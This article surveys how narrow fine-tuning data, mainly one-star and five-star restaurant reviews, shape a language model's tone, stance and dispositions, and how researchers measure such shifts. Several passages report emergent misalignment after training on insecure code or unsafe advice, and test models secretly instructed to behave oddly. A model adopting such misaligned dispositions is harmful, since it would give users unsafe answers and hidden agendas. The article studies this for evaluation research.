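# How Narrow Training Data Shapes the Dispositions of Language Models

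## What it means for a model to pick up a disposition from its texts

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its developers first train it on an enormous mixed collection of writing. They, or anyone else with access to the model, may then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller collection, such as legal opinions or customer-service chats. Afterwards the model usually writes like the smaller collection. Sometimes a new tone, opinion or way of acting also turns up in its answers on subjects that don't appear in the smaller collection. Anyone who tests the model only on the job they trained it for will miss this.

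In *Polling Latent Opinions* (2022), Feldman, Foulds and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI, on only one-star restaurant reviews and another copy on only five-star reviews. When prompted about a restaurant, the one-star copy predictably describes rude servers and the five-star copy describes excellent bacon. Suppose both copies are then asked whether the town should build a tram line, and the one-star copy gives a scathing answer. It may only be reusing stock phrases of complaint, it may have become negative about everything, or it may have acquired something more like an opinion, such as that people who offer a service to the public will let you down. Knowing what the training fixes and what it leaves open helps explain why these possibilities are hard to tell apart from one answer.

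### Predicting the next token

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats.

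Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that the token which really came next in the training text gets a higher probability. The quantity to be minimised is the cross-entropy loss. Jurafsky and Martin write it, for a stretch of $T$ tokens, as

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \hat{y}_t[w_{t+1}]$$

where $\hat{y}_t[w_{t+1}]$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. If the model gave that token 0.44, it adds about 0.82 to the sum (with natural logarithms). If the model gave it 0.04, it adds about 3.2. Confident mistakes are expensive.

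The first round of this training, on billions of tokens from the web and from books, yields a base model, which only continues text. Developers then turn it into an assistant. According to the textbook, they train it first on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses ranked by people or another model, and finally with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. An assistant therefore already has its own way of responding before anyone trains it on restaurant reviews.

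Fine-tuning on reviews uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining. Only the texts are new, as if the reviews came at the end of the pretraining data.

Many experiments on narrow data leave the original weights alone and train a low-rank adapter instead. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *LoRA*, introduced the method. The adapter replaces each chosen weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

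where $W$ stays frozen, $\gamma$ is a constant, and training changes only the thin matrices $B$ and $A$. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 16, $B$ and $A$ together have about 131,000, less than one per cent of that. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues could cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000. Adapters also suit comparisons, because an experimenter can attach a one-star adapter, take it off, attach a five-star one, and know that everything else in the model is identical.

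A small adapter seems to learn as much as ordinary fine-tuning does from small and medium-sized datasets. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments from the AI company Thinking Machines, found that adapters matched full fine-tuning on such datasets if they covered all the weight matrices, and fell behind when the dataset exceeded their capacity. There is also evidence that what adapters learn is not shallower. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained models to give unsafe advice on one subject and counted unsafe answers on others. For a given rate of unsafe answers on the trained subject, the rate on other subjects was similar whether they had trained an adapter or all the weights. So unsafe advice spreads to other subjects with either method.

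### Why the model copies the proportions of its corpus

Take an invented corpus in which the words "The waiter was" occur 1,000 times, followed 800 times by "rude" and 200 times by "slow". Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to "rude", and let "slow" have the rest. The average loss at this point in the text is

$$L(q) = -0.8\log q - 0.2\log(1-q)$$

An even split, $q = 0.5$, gives a loss of 0.693. The loss falls to 0.500 at $q = 0.8$, then rises to 0.640 at $q = 0.95$ because each of the 200 slow waiters now adds a very large loss. The minimum is at exactly 0.8, the proportion in the corpus.

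The individual training steps also move the model towards $q = 0.8$. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) gives the gradient with respect to the model's raw scores, after each example, as the predicted distribution minus the one-hot vector for the actual next token. At $q = 0.5$, each of the 800 rude waiters pushes the model towards "rude" by 0.5, and each of the 200 slow ones pushes it away by 0.5, for an average push of 0.3 towards "rude". At $q = 0.8$, each example still pushes the model, but the pushes cancel out. The paper also isolates how much a model reduces its loss by reproducing the frequencies of its training set, compared with a reference distribution that treats all the entities in the data alike.

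For any corpus, the loss equals a constant (the unpredictability of the text itself) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the corpus's distribution and the model's and is zero only when they agree. Trauger and Tewari (2025), in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, extend this from single tokens to whole texts. If training brings the next-token probabilities to their true values, random sampling produces texts in the same proportions as the source. Their result assumes unlimited data and a fully minimised loss. A short fine-tuning run has neither, so real models match their corpora only roughly.

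The match also depends on how tokens are sampled. Many systems sharpen the probabilities before sampling by lowering a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the 80 per cent of rude waiters becomes 94 per cent, and a program that always takes the most likely token will never mention a slow waiter. A model can therefore look more uniformly hostile than the reviews it learned from without having learned any extra hostility.

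### What the loss leaves open

The loss is an average over contexts that occur in the corpus. The question "Should the town build a tram line?" occurs in no restaurant review, so the model's answer to it doesn't affect the loss. Two fine-tuned copies could predict reviews equally well and still give opposite answers to the tram question.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, demonstrated this with a toy language in which every string consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Two rules describe it: the counts match, and no a ever follows a b. They trained a small model on such strings and then gave it openings like "abaa", which already break the second rule and so never occur in training. The model still made the counts match in 43.7 per cent of cases, averaged over 20 training runs. They also trained two comparison models with an extra penalty,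 one on helpful and one on poisoned examples. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they kept the counting rule. The loss therefore cannot explain the 43.7 per cent, which Reizinger and colleagues attribute to inductive bias, the built-in tendency of a network and its training method to favour some solutions over others.

Reizinger and colleagues answer the objection that real language has no openings of strictly zero probability. They prove, for an idealised source of text, that a model can come arbitrarily close to the true distribution and still lack one of its abilities, in their case picking up a task from examples in the prompt. The difference lies in text so rare that it hardly affects the average.

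*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) connects this problem to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the colour "grue", roughly green until some future date and blue from then on. Every green emerald anyone has seen is equally good evidence that emeralds are green and that they are grue, so the choice between the two hypotheses depends on which one the learner favours by default.

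A fine-tuned language model's defaults come largely from its earlier training. The model uses the same weights for text about restaurants and text about trams, so an update that makes "rude" more likely after "The waiter was" will generally change other predictions too. Which predictions change, and in which direction, depends on how the model already represents things. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) provides direct evidence. It applied the same fine-tuning, on insecure computer code, to copies of a model saved at different points of its first training. Training on such code can produce emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour after training on a narrow harmful task. Some copies became measurably more misaligned and others became slightly safer, which no one could have predicted from the dataset alone.

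### Tone, stance and conduct

Tone is how a text sounds, such as warm, harsh or formal, whatever it asserts. Valence is only whether a text is positive or negative. Stance is the opinion or evaluation a text expresses on some question. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which is negative in tone but supportive in stance. A regular customer's miserable post about a favourite café closing down is also negative in tone but supportive of the café.

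A stance also needs a target. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) contrasts it with ideology, which is stable and not tied to one target. In the review case, contempt for a particular diner is a stance. If a model goes on to show contempt for hotels, dentists and tram operators, it has moved from a view about one target towards a general outlook, and that move needs explaining.

Conduct is what the model does, such as answering or declining a request, agreeing with a false claim, or putting a security hole in a program it writes. Conduct may not match tone or stance, since a cheerful reply may recommend a dangerous dose.

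One-star restaurant reviews sound angry, condemn the restaurant, and always find fault. Training a model to fit them rewards all three traits, so a hostile answer about trams could come from any of them.

### Dispositions and personas

A disposition is a stable tendency of a model to respond in a certain way across many prompts. This definition is functional. It concerns which outputs follow from which inputs, so researchers can check for a disposition by counting responses. Research on the subject borrows much of its vocabulary, including words like "belief", from psychology, where dispositions are the underlying tendencies that shape how people respond. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) use "belief" for a pattern of responses that behaves as a psychological theory predicts a belief would. They make no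 claim about experience, and studying how reviews affect a model does not require assuming that the model feels annoyed.

A disposition must be stable, so a single rude answer doesn't establish one. Even a regular pattern may be something else. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) warns of response bias, where a model reacts to the format of a question rather than its content. For example, a model that tends to pick the first option will look gloomy on any questionnaire that lists the gloomy option first. A model's description of itself is not conclusive either. Models frequently report low impulsivity, but *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) cautions that what a model reports on a questionnaire may not carry over into its behavior.

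A persona is a broader pattern of behaviour that fits one description of a character, such as "sycophantic" or "unsafe", across tasks. Mukherjee and colleagues measure it as the share of sampled answers that show the described behaviour. They call prompts in-domain if the training data cover their subject and out-of-domain if not, and they say a persona generalises when training in one domain makes it appear in another. Deciding what counts as out-of-domain takes some judgement. For a model trained on restaurant reviews, a question about a hotel is formally out-of-domain, but it is so close to the training texts that a complaint in the answer is weak evidence of generalisation, so a question about the tram line is a better test.

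### Three accounts of what the training installs

Wu and colleagues, whose experiment trained models on reactions written from one belief about the self at a time, distinguish three things that narrow training might leave behind. They call them an association, a register and a construct. Carried over to the one-star copy, they come to this:

| What training installs | What should happen on unrelated prompts |
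|---|---|
| Associations with particular wording | Answers may change, but in no consistent direction. Complaints appear mainly where a prompt resembles a review. |
| A general negative tone | Everything negative becomes likelier together, whatever the subject and whatever the particular complaint. |
| An underlying belief or persona | Answers shift towards one particular view or character wherever it has a bearing, and shift less towards other views that are just as negative. |

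A hostile answer about trams counts against the first account, at least if the hostility recurs across many subjects and phrasings. It doesn't help distinguish between the other two accounts. An experimenter can test those by using training sets that are equally negative but about different things.

An experimenter could fine-tune copies of a model on two more sets of one-star reviews, matched for anger and length. The writers of the first set think that businesses cheat, while the writers of the second blame themselves for always choosing badly and think they should have known. The experimenter would then ask both copies whether a landlord is likely to return a deposit, and how someone speaking in the first person expects to do in an exam. If training installs a general tone, both copies' answers should become more pessimistic to a similar degree on both questions. If it installs the belief,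 the first copy should change most on the landlord question and the second most on the exam question. If it installs only associations with wording, neither copy should shift consistently on either question once the experimenter has removed the phrases that the reviews and questions share.

These accounts can all be true at once. A single fine-tuned copy could repeat stock phrases, sound sourer overall and lean towards one belief, so an experiment has to measure how much of the shift is due to the belief after controlling for tone and wording.

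## How a learned disposition is measured

One early way to test whether a model takes its character from its training texts was to score both with the same instrument. In *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models*, Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula (2022) scored GPT-2 and a held-out part of WebText, the collection of web pages from which its training data came, on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits that includes extraversion and agreeableness. When GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, its scores had almost the same distribution as those of the web pages. When it continued statements from a personality questionnaire, its scores diverged from theirs. For extraversion, the distance between the two distributions rose from 0.05 to 0.63, where zero means they are identical.

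The answer therefore depended on the prompt. Even a perfect match would not have shown which feature of the web pages mattered, because there was no second GPT-2 trained on pages that differed in only one respect. In more recent experiments, researchers train such a second model for comparison.

### Matched datasets and matched models

Measuring a learned disposition starts with preparing the training texts. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) had a language model answer each of 200 economics questions in a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced version. The model wrote all the versions in one go so that they would differ only in slant. Its instructions ruled out parties, politicians and partisan vocabulary, and the experimenters then checked by hand and by keyword that the answers stuck to economics. Real restaurant reviews are harder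 to match. One-star reviews may be longer than five-star ones, or more often about the service than the food, and experimenters can balance only the differences they think of.

Next, the experimenter trains one copy of the same starting model on each dataset, with the same settings, and asks the copies about subjects the data don't cover. It helps to include control questions, whose answers shouldn't change. Graham and colleagues asked, for example, whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, and their economics models barely changed on such questions. But a model they trained on pseudoscientific food-safety advice moved by 0.59 on the control questions and 0.88 on health questions, on a scale from 0 (scientific) to 1 (credulous). The scores probably reflected writing style as well as beliefs, so the 0.88 may overstate how much the model's beliefs about health changed.

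The basic result is the shift from baseline. For a prompt $p$, it is

$$\Delta(p) = \bar{s}(p, m_{\text{ft}}) - \bar{s}(p, m_{\text{base}})$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average score over repeated answers, $m_{\text{ft}}$ is the fine-tuned model and $m_{\text{base}}$ is the same model before fine-tuning (which may already be an assistant, so it need not be a base model in the strict sense). The experimenter then averages the shift over many prompts.

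A disposition can be measured by averaging the scores given to a model's conversations or by counting the conversations that reach a threshold. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a testing tool from the AI company Anthropic, uses the elicitation rate, which is the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10 for the behaviour being tested. This rate counts only clear cases, so if training moved every conversation's score from 2 to 6, the rate would stay at zero while the average score tripled.

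Neither measure works well when the model starts near one end of the scale. Gupta and colleagues gave ten copies of a model secret instructions to behave oddly, and Bloom could tell nine of them from ordinary copies. The tenth had instructions to promote itself, but the ordinary model promoted itself just as much. A shift of zero may therefore mean only that the model already had the trait. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, reduce a related problem by converting scores from 0 to 100 into log-odds, which stretches the ends of the scale. A rise from 1 to 5 then counts more than eight times as much as a rise from 50 to 54.

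### Why the untrained model is not enough

In a hypothetical experiment, four models each answer 500 questions about trams, dentists and tax forms, and the experimenter counts the scathing answers. The first model has had no additional training. The other three have been trained further on one-star restaurant reviews, five-star restaurant reviews and neutral restaurant descriptions, respectively.

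| Model | Scathing answers | Shift from untrained model | Shift after subtracting the neutral control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10% | – | – |
| Neutral descriptions | 22% | +12 points | 0 |
| One-star reviews | 34% | +24 points | +12 points |
| Five-star reviews | 16% | +6 points | −6 points |

Half of the one-star model's apparent hostility disappears when it is compared with the neutral control instead of the untrained model. Training on any text by restaurant customers makes the model blunter, perhaps because it weakens some of the politeness that the developers trained into the assistant. The five-star model looks more hostile than the untrained model, as if praise had made it hostile, but it is less hostile than the neutral control. Relative to that control, praise and complaint have opposite effects, as they should if the model is learning from the difference between them.

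Wu and colleagues had models choose among six first-person replies to everyday situations, each expressing a different belief about the self. In three models, adapters trained on emotionally neutral replies raised the rate of choosing the "worthy" reply by 14 to 24 percentage points over the untrained model. Adapters trained on "worthy" replies raised it by only a further 5 to 17 points. Comparing these adapters only with the untrained model would have attributed the whole increase to the belief. Averaging over all six beliefs hides this problem, because the neutral adapter's gains for some replies equal its losses for others.

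Neutral text is difficult to find. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on balanced economics answers, and it still moved to the right of where it started. They conclude that "balanced" economics has right-leaning implications relative to that model. The balanced data show that not just any economics text would have produced the left-leaning model's shift, but they don't provide a neutral point to measure from. The gap between the left-trained and right-trained models doesn't require one, because it stays the same wherever the centre is placed. However, the gap doesn't show which model moved more.

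### Scoring what a model writes

Free generation, where the model writes an answer, is the test format closest to ordinary use. Each answer is only one of many the model could give, so experimenters sample repeatedly. Gupta and colleagues found that repeated answers agree when a scenario almost always or almost never produces the behaviour, and vary when the rate is in between. Results also depend on who asks the questions, which in Bloom is another model playing the user. With GPT-5 in that role, a copy instructed to grow ever peppier scored about one point above its baseline, and about six points above it with other models.

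The experimenter then has to turn the text into a number. Two easy, repeatable methods are counting words and running a sentiment classifier, a program that labels text as positive or negative. But these methods measure only wording and tone, and the open question is usually whether anything else has changed.

Word lists can also fail to measure the trait they were designed to measure. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, counted typical refusal phrases. The models that human raters found more guarded tended to use fewer of these phrases (a correlation of −0.42), and Contreras dropped the measure. Classifier scores can depend on the length of the text. Karra and colleagues found that their classifier gave most long documents a score near the neutral midpoint, and that scoring only the first sentence of GPT-2's answers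 gave different personality profiles from scoring the whole answer. If fine-tuning on reviews makes a model's answers shorter, that alone can change its score.

### How far to trust a model judge

Most recent experiments use a model judge, which can assess stance and conduct as well as tone. Its reliability varies widely with the task, and it does well when it only has to sort answers into clear categories. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, the judge identified which of two opposed actions a piece of advice recommended, and it matched the researchers' labels in all 100 cases they checked. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) found that a judge labelling stereotypes agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other.

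Grading by degree is harder. The best judge in Bloom had a correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts, but that figure may be too high because Gupta and colleagues had refined their instructions partly on that judge's mistakes. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), the correlation was 0.58 for image generation but only 0.17 for outreach messages and 0.16 for invented acronyms. People also disagree about such things, and a judge can hardly be expected to agree with them more than they agree with one another. Small models make poor judges. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested two, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and found correlations with human ratings of 0.34 and 0.28.

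Researchers often defend a judge by showing that a second judge agrees with it. Graham and colleagues report correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 between their judge and three other models, two of them from other companies. Hunter and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 with a second judge, but they only spot-checked their judge against people. Such agreement makes it unlikely that one judge's quirks produced the result, but all the judges could still share a bias, and the two small judges did agree with each other more than either agreed with people.

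Raters can also reach a high percentage of agreement by chance. If two raters each call 90 per cent of answers "not hostile" at random, they will agree 82 per cent of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges and found that raw agreement exceeded agreement corrected for chance by 33 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Consistency can also be misleading, because a judge that always prefers the first of two answers will give the same verdict on every run. The paper found that judges with consistent verdicts often had a severe bias towards an option's position.

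Some of these errors matter less than others when measuring a shift. If a judge scores every answer 20 points too high, the error disappears when the untrained model's score is subtracted from the trained model's. That works only if the judge stays the same, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that grade essays, warns that providers can change or withdraw a model mid-study. An error that depends on style is worse, because fine-tuning changes style. When Contreras asked for ratings of verbosity, meaning unrequested disclaimers, preambles and offers, the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.87 with word count but only 0.44 with the human scores. If fine-tuning had only lengthened the answers, those judges would probably have reported a new trait.

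### Forced choice without a judge

An experimenter can avoid judges altogether by writing the possible replies in advance and checking which one the model finds most probable. Wu and colleagues score a reply, made up of the tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, by its length-normalised log-likelihood:

$$\ell = \frac{\log P(w_1 \mid c) + \log P(w_2 \mid c, w_1) + \dots + \log P(w_n \mid c, w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})}{n}$$

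Here $c$ is the context, the text before the reply, and each $P$ is the probability of one token given $c$ and the earlier tokens of the reply. The reply with the highest score counts as the model's choice.

Dividing the sum of the logarithms by length keeps the measure from favoring short replies, since every extra token makes a reply less probable. For example, if one reply has 5 tokens, each with a probability of 0.3, and another has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, the sums are −6.0 and −13.9, and the short reply scores higher only because it is short. The averages are −1.2 and −0.7, so the long reply scores higher.

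The forced-choice method generates no text, so it avoids sampling noise and judging errors, but it can't easily show whether the model is responding to the situation. To check this, Wu and colleagues scored the same replies after the contentless prompt "Say something." and subtracted those scores from the originals. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, this reduced the shift towards the trained belief from about 22 points to 6, and the shift no longer favoured that belief over others of the same valence. Most of the original shift was therefore a general preference for certain replies, whatever the question. This could be a disposition or only a learned preference for a certain kind of sentence, and the forced choice alone can't distinguish the two.

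A simpler method is to have the model answer A or B and count the letters. Graham and colleagues used this to check their judge, and it reproduced the pattern across subjects. Models may favour an option because of its place in the list, so the order should vary. *Narrative Landscape* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2026) had models pick 20 story elements from a list of 200, and reshuffled the list for each of 160 runs. It also found that summary scores can miss a change in which options a model picks. When GPT-5 was told to write as an optimist and as a pessimist, it was about equally consistent and drew on about as many options in both cases, but it picked quite different elements.

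### When self-reports and behaviour disagree

Questionnaires are the simplest instrument, since the experimenter just asks the model what it is like, but the answers predict little about its behavior. Contreras wrote 300 items about things that language models do, such as refusing too often, and compared the self-reports of 25 models with human ratings of their answers to ordinary requests. The human ratings correlated moderately with those of model judges (0.51 on average) but hardly at all with the self-reports (0.09). For guardedness, which had the most reliable human ratings, the correlation with self-reports was −0.14. Only verbosity showed a sizeable positive correlation (0.40), and with 25 models even that could be chance. The models gave very stable answers, so noise alone doesn't explain the weak correlations. But rewording the items as short scenarios produced an unrelated ranking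 of the models.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* turned questionnaire items into requests for advice. In one, a person has five minutes to decide on a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but on dilemmas where people were divided, most of the models recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

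Self-reports can predict behaviour better when they ask about a specific task. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about their intentions in a task, such as whether they meant to turn over cards cautiously in a gambling game, and then gave them the task in the same conversation. Across tasks on risk, sycophancy and honesty, the average correlation between stated intentions and behaviour was 0.40, about the same as such questions achieve with people. Big Five personality questions predicted almost nothing. When the researchers moved the task to a new conversation, the correlation for honesty, which they measured by how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy, fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. For sycophancy it fell from 0.47 to −0.07, because the earlier agreement had come from the models reading their own answers, and they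 behaved differently without the questionnaire in the conversation.

Most of this evidence compares different models, while a fine-tuning experiment compares one model before and after, so self-reports might register a change even if they can't rank models. Hunter and colleagues cite work in which emergently misaligned models could recognise their own misalignment. Wu and colleagues found more mixed results. On standard scales of traits such as self-esteem and loneliness, their trained models moved in the direction of the training data's valence, but the scales mostly failed to show which belief the data had expressed. A questionnaire might therefore show that a model trained on complaints has become gloomier without showing what it is gloomy about.

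### Ruling out luck, copying and damage

A random seed sets details of training such as an adapter's starting values and the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data with different seeds give slightly different models. Wu and colleagues repeated the training with three seeds in four of their ten models. Each model's results differed by less than three points across seeds, while the shifts themselves were around 20 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the shifts in those models. Hunter and colleagues had 240 combinations of trait, method and model to test, and used one seed for each. Their broad patterns draw on many runs, but a surprising effect of one trait on another could be due to chance.

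Copying is a more serious alternative explanation, because a model that only repeats phrases can look as if it had generalised when the test questions resemble the training texts. None of the 576 replies in Wu and colleagues' test appeared word for word in the training data, and 1.7 per cent shared a run of five words with it. Similar wording still explained part of the effect, though not all of it. When the items are ranked by how much more the target reply resembled the training texts than the other replies did, the top third shifted by 39 points and the bottom third by 15.

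Fine-tuning can also damage a model, and a judge may score garbled text as hostile or harmful. In their tests for emergent misalignment, Wu and colleagues therefore counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Hunter and colleagues first ask their judge whether an answer contains any evidence about the trait, and discard it if not. Such filters are sensible, but they change the denominator. If 40 of 100 answers are incoherent and 18 of the rest are scathing, the rate is 18 per cent of all answers but 30 per cent of the coherent ones. Readers need to know which rate is being reported. Testing an unrelated skill also helps to detect damage. Nearly all of Graham and colleagues' models stayed within one percentage point of the original on school mathematics problems, but the one trained on pseudoscience lost 16 points, which makes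 its extreme answers harder to interpret.

Few-shot prompting tests whether fine-tuning does more than showing the model a few of the same texts. Graham and colleagues put five of the training examples into the untrained model's prompt, repeated this with five random selections, and measured the shift in the same way. If it equals the shift from fine-tuning, the model already connected such texts with such an outlook, and a few examples were enough to bring that out. Any excess from fine-tuning, which they call amplification, is due to the training. However, the fine-tuned economics models learned from 200 examples and the prompted ones saw only five, so some of the excess may come from the number of examples rather than from the change to the weights.

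## Models trained on rated reviews

Reviews suit experiments on learned tone because each one includes a star rating from its writer, and websites hold millions of them. Most of these experiments date from 2017 to 2022 and are now outdated. The models were small and only continued text, and the researchers mostly wanted to control the tone of generated reviews rather than find out what else the training had changed. The results are still useful because a set of one-star reviews is about as uniform in opinion as a natural dataset gets.

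### The Yelp experiment

Feldman and colleagues wanted a substitute for opinion polls. If a model fine-tuned on a group's writing reproduces the group's views, researchers can ask the model questions that nobody asked the group. Yelp restaurant reviews made a good test case because the star ratings show what the reviewers thought. The team fine-tuned 48 copies of the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and concentrated on American-style restaurants, for which they had 1.8 million reviews.

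The models needed a fair amount of data. In a preliminary test on star ratings and vote counts alone, a model trained on 6,000 lines reproduced the real distribution poorly (a correlation of 0.36) and made formatting errors. With 50,000 lines, the correlation rose to 0.96 and the errors disappeared.

The next models were trained on reviews of every rating, each followed by its stars. Given only the prompt "review:", a model trained on 50,000 of them wrote 9,228 usable reviews, whose star ratings had nearly the same distribution as the real ones (a correlation of 0.996). But a sentiment classifier labelled 75 per cent of the generated reviews positive, against 66 per cent of real ones. Feldman and colleagues had discarded 772 outputs that ran too long to reach a rating, which may explain part of the gap, since complaints tend to be long. Even if all 772 had been complaints, though, 69 per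 cent of the outputs would have been positive.

The gap became much larger when the researchers prompted the model with "No vegetarian options". Of the 75 real reviews with that phrase, the classifier called 59 negative. The model continued the phrase with mostly positive reviews, and its star ratings correlated at −0.63 with the real ones. To get one-star reviews reliably, the researchers had to open with "Everything about this place is terrible" and then condemn the food and the staff. Training on equal numbers of reviews for each rating didn't solve the problem.

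Feldman and colleagues then trained five separate models, each on 50,000 reviews of a single rating, and gave each model prompts mentioning no, some, several and many vegetarian options. This time, the balance of positive and negative reviews across ratings had a correlation of 0.9997 with the balance in the real reviews. They think this works because each rating has its own "linguistic population".

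They also counted emotional words, using a standard dictionary that sorts words into categories:

| Reviews | Positive-emotion words | Negative-emotion words |
|---|---|---|
| One-star, real | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| One-star, generated | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| Five-star, real | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| Five-star, generated | 7.2% | 0.4% |

Each model's word use shifted towards that of its training reviews but remained less extreme. The one-star model used about a quarter fewer negative words than real one-star reviews, and the five-star model used about an eighth fewer positive words than real five-star reviews. Word counts are an imperfect measure of sentiment, however, because even the real one-star reviews in the table contain more positive-emotion words than negative ones. Presumably the count includes the "good" in "not good".

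### How much the match proves

The correlation of 0.9997 rests on only five widely spread points, one per rating. In the real reviews that mention vegetarian options, the share of positive ones from one star to five was 0, 2, 41, 92 and 97 per cent. If the five models had instead produced 15, 20, 45, 80 and 85 per cent, they would have been far too positive at the low ratings and too negative at the high ones, yet the correlation would still have been 0.999. The correlation shows that the models came out in the right order with roughly the right spacing, but it doesn't show that they matched the reviewers' opinions.

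The same classifier scored the real and generated reviews, so errors that affect both equally cancel out. But it only outputs "positive" or "negative", so it can't distinguish mild complaints from furious ones or show whether the generated reviews contain the same complaints as the real ones.

In their most ambitious test, Feldman and colleagues removed every review containing the words "vegetarian options", retrained the single-rating models and gave them the same prompts. They reported the result for three-star reviews, where opinion is most divided. The paper gives the real reviews as 40.3 per cent positive, though its own counts (40 out of 97) come to 41.2 per cent. Of the reviews written by the model that had seen the phrase, 40.7 per cent were positive, compared with 37.6 per cent for the model that hadn't seen it. They call this extrapolation, and add that random samples of 26 real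 reviews were, on average, further from the true split than the model was.

The vegetarian test has several problems. The filter removed only the exact phrase, so the training data could still include veggie burgers, vegetarian menus and options for vegetarians. With only 97 real reviews, the true share could plausibly lie between about 31 and 51 per cent, so the test couldn't have detected a moderate error. The comparison with 26 real reviews mostly reflects sample size, because the model's figure came from 1,000 generated reviews and so had much less noise. A model could also pass while ignoring the prompt. If three-star reviews in general are about 40 per cent positive, a model that writes average three-star reviews will get the vegetarian question right without having learned anything about vegetarians.

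Every prompt in the study, including those on vegetarian options, was about restaurants, so the study can't show whether the one-star model would have been just as negative about an unrelated subject, such as a tram line.

### Why a balanced corpus still produced praise

The positive lean of the mixed models is puzzling because a model that fits its corpus should reproduce the corpus's proportions. Feldman and colleagues suspect that GPT-2's earlier training caused it. When they prompted the untuned model for a typical Yelp review, it tended to give four stars. They also mention that language models of the time handled negation poorly, so "no vegetarian options" may have had much the same effect as "vegetarian options". The phrase's rarity probably contributed too. If the 75 reviews containing it were the only ones among the 1.8 million, a random sample of 50,000 would include about two of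 them.

Earlier training can't be the whole explanation, because *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2018) reports a similar positive lean in a model that had no earlier training. The model suggested phrases on a phone keyboard, predicting each word from the four before it using counts from Yelp reviews. It was also trained on equal numbers of reviews for each rating. The researchers chose 500 places in real reviews and asked crowd workers which was more positive, the suggested phrase or the reviewer's actual next words. Workers picked the suggestion in 164 of 263 cases at the start of a sentence, and in 112 of the 184 mid-sentence cases where they saw a difference. Single-word suggestions had no clear lean.

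One-star reviews are longer on average than five-star ones (147 words against 115), so length doesn't explain this. Arnold and colleagues suggest that even angry reviews contain friendly phrases, such as "a friend recommended this to me", and that some begin with the good points. The way the keyboard chose suggestions may also matter. It looked for the most probable phrase, so if praise is more formulaic than complaint, it will suggest a stock phrase of praise even when complaints are just as common in total.

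In a separate experiment, Arnold and colleagues tested whether such suggestions influence people. They asked 38 participants to write four restaurant reviews each on their phones, two about good experiences and two about bad ones. The keyboard favoured positive phrases for half of the reviews and negative phrases for the other half. The instructions presented the phrases as time-saving "shortcuts". Annotators then rated the positive content of every sentence from 0 to 2. The average was 1.22 with positive suggestions and 0.98 with negative ones. This difference was about three-quarters as large as the difference associated with one extra star in the writer's own rating of the restaurant.

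Negative content didn't change significantly, possibly because even the "negative" keyboard's suggestions were slightly positive on average. Participants also left more favourable comments about the positive keyboard. The study had no group without suggestions, and some participants may have guessed that the researchers were interested in sentiment. It still makes it plausible that a positive or negative slant in a model trained on reviews can carry over into what its users write.

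### Putting the rating before the text

Feldman and colleagues' mixed models had another handicap, which is that the stars came after the review. A model that writes from left to right learns

$$P(\text{review}) \times P(\text{stars} \mid \text{review})$$

so it chooses a rating to fit a review that already exists. If the stars come first, it learns

$$P(\text{stars}) \times P(\text{review} \mid \text{stars})$$

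Both products describe the same set of reviews and ratings, but only the second lets someone fix the rating at one star and then ask for the text.

Ficler and Goldberg (2017) had already conditioned a language model on labels in this way in *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*. Their model was a recurrent network, the usual kind before GPT. They split about a million film reviews into 2.8 million sentences and labelled each sentence for sentiment, theme, length, personal voice, professional style and heavy use of adjectives. The network received all six labels at every word. People shown one sentence generated as positive and one generated as negative identified the positive one in 86 per cent of pairs.

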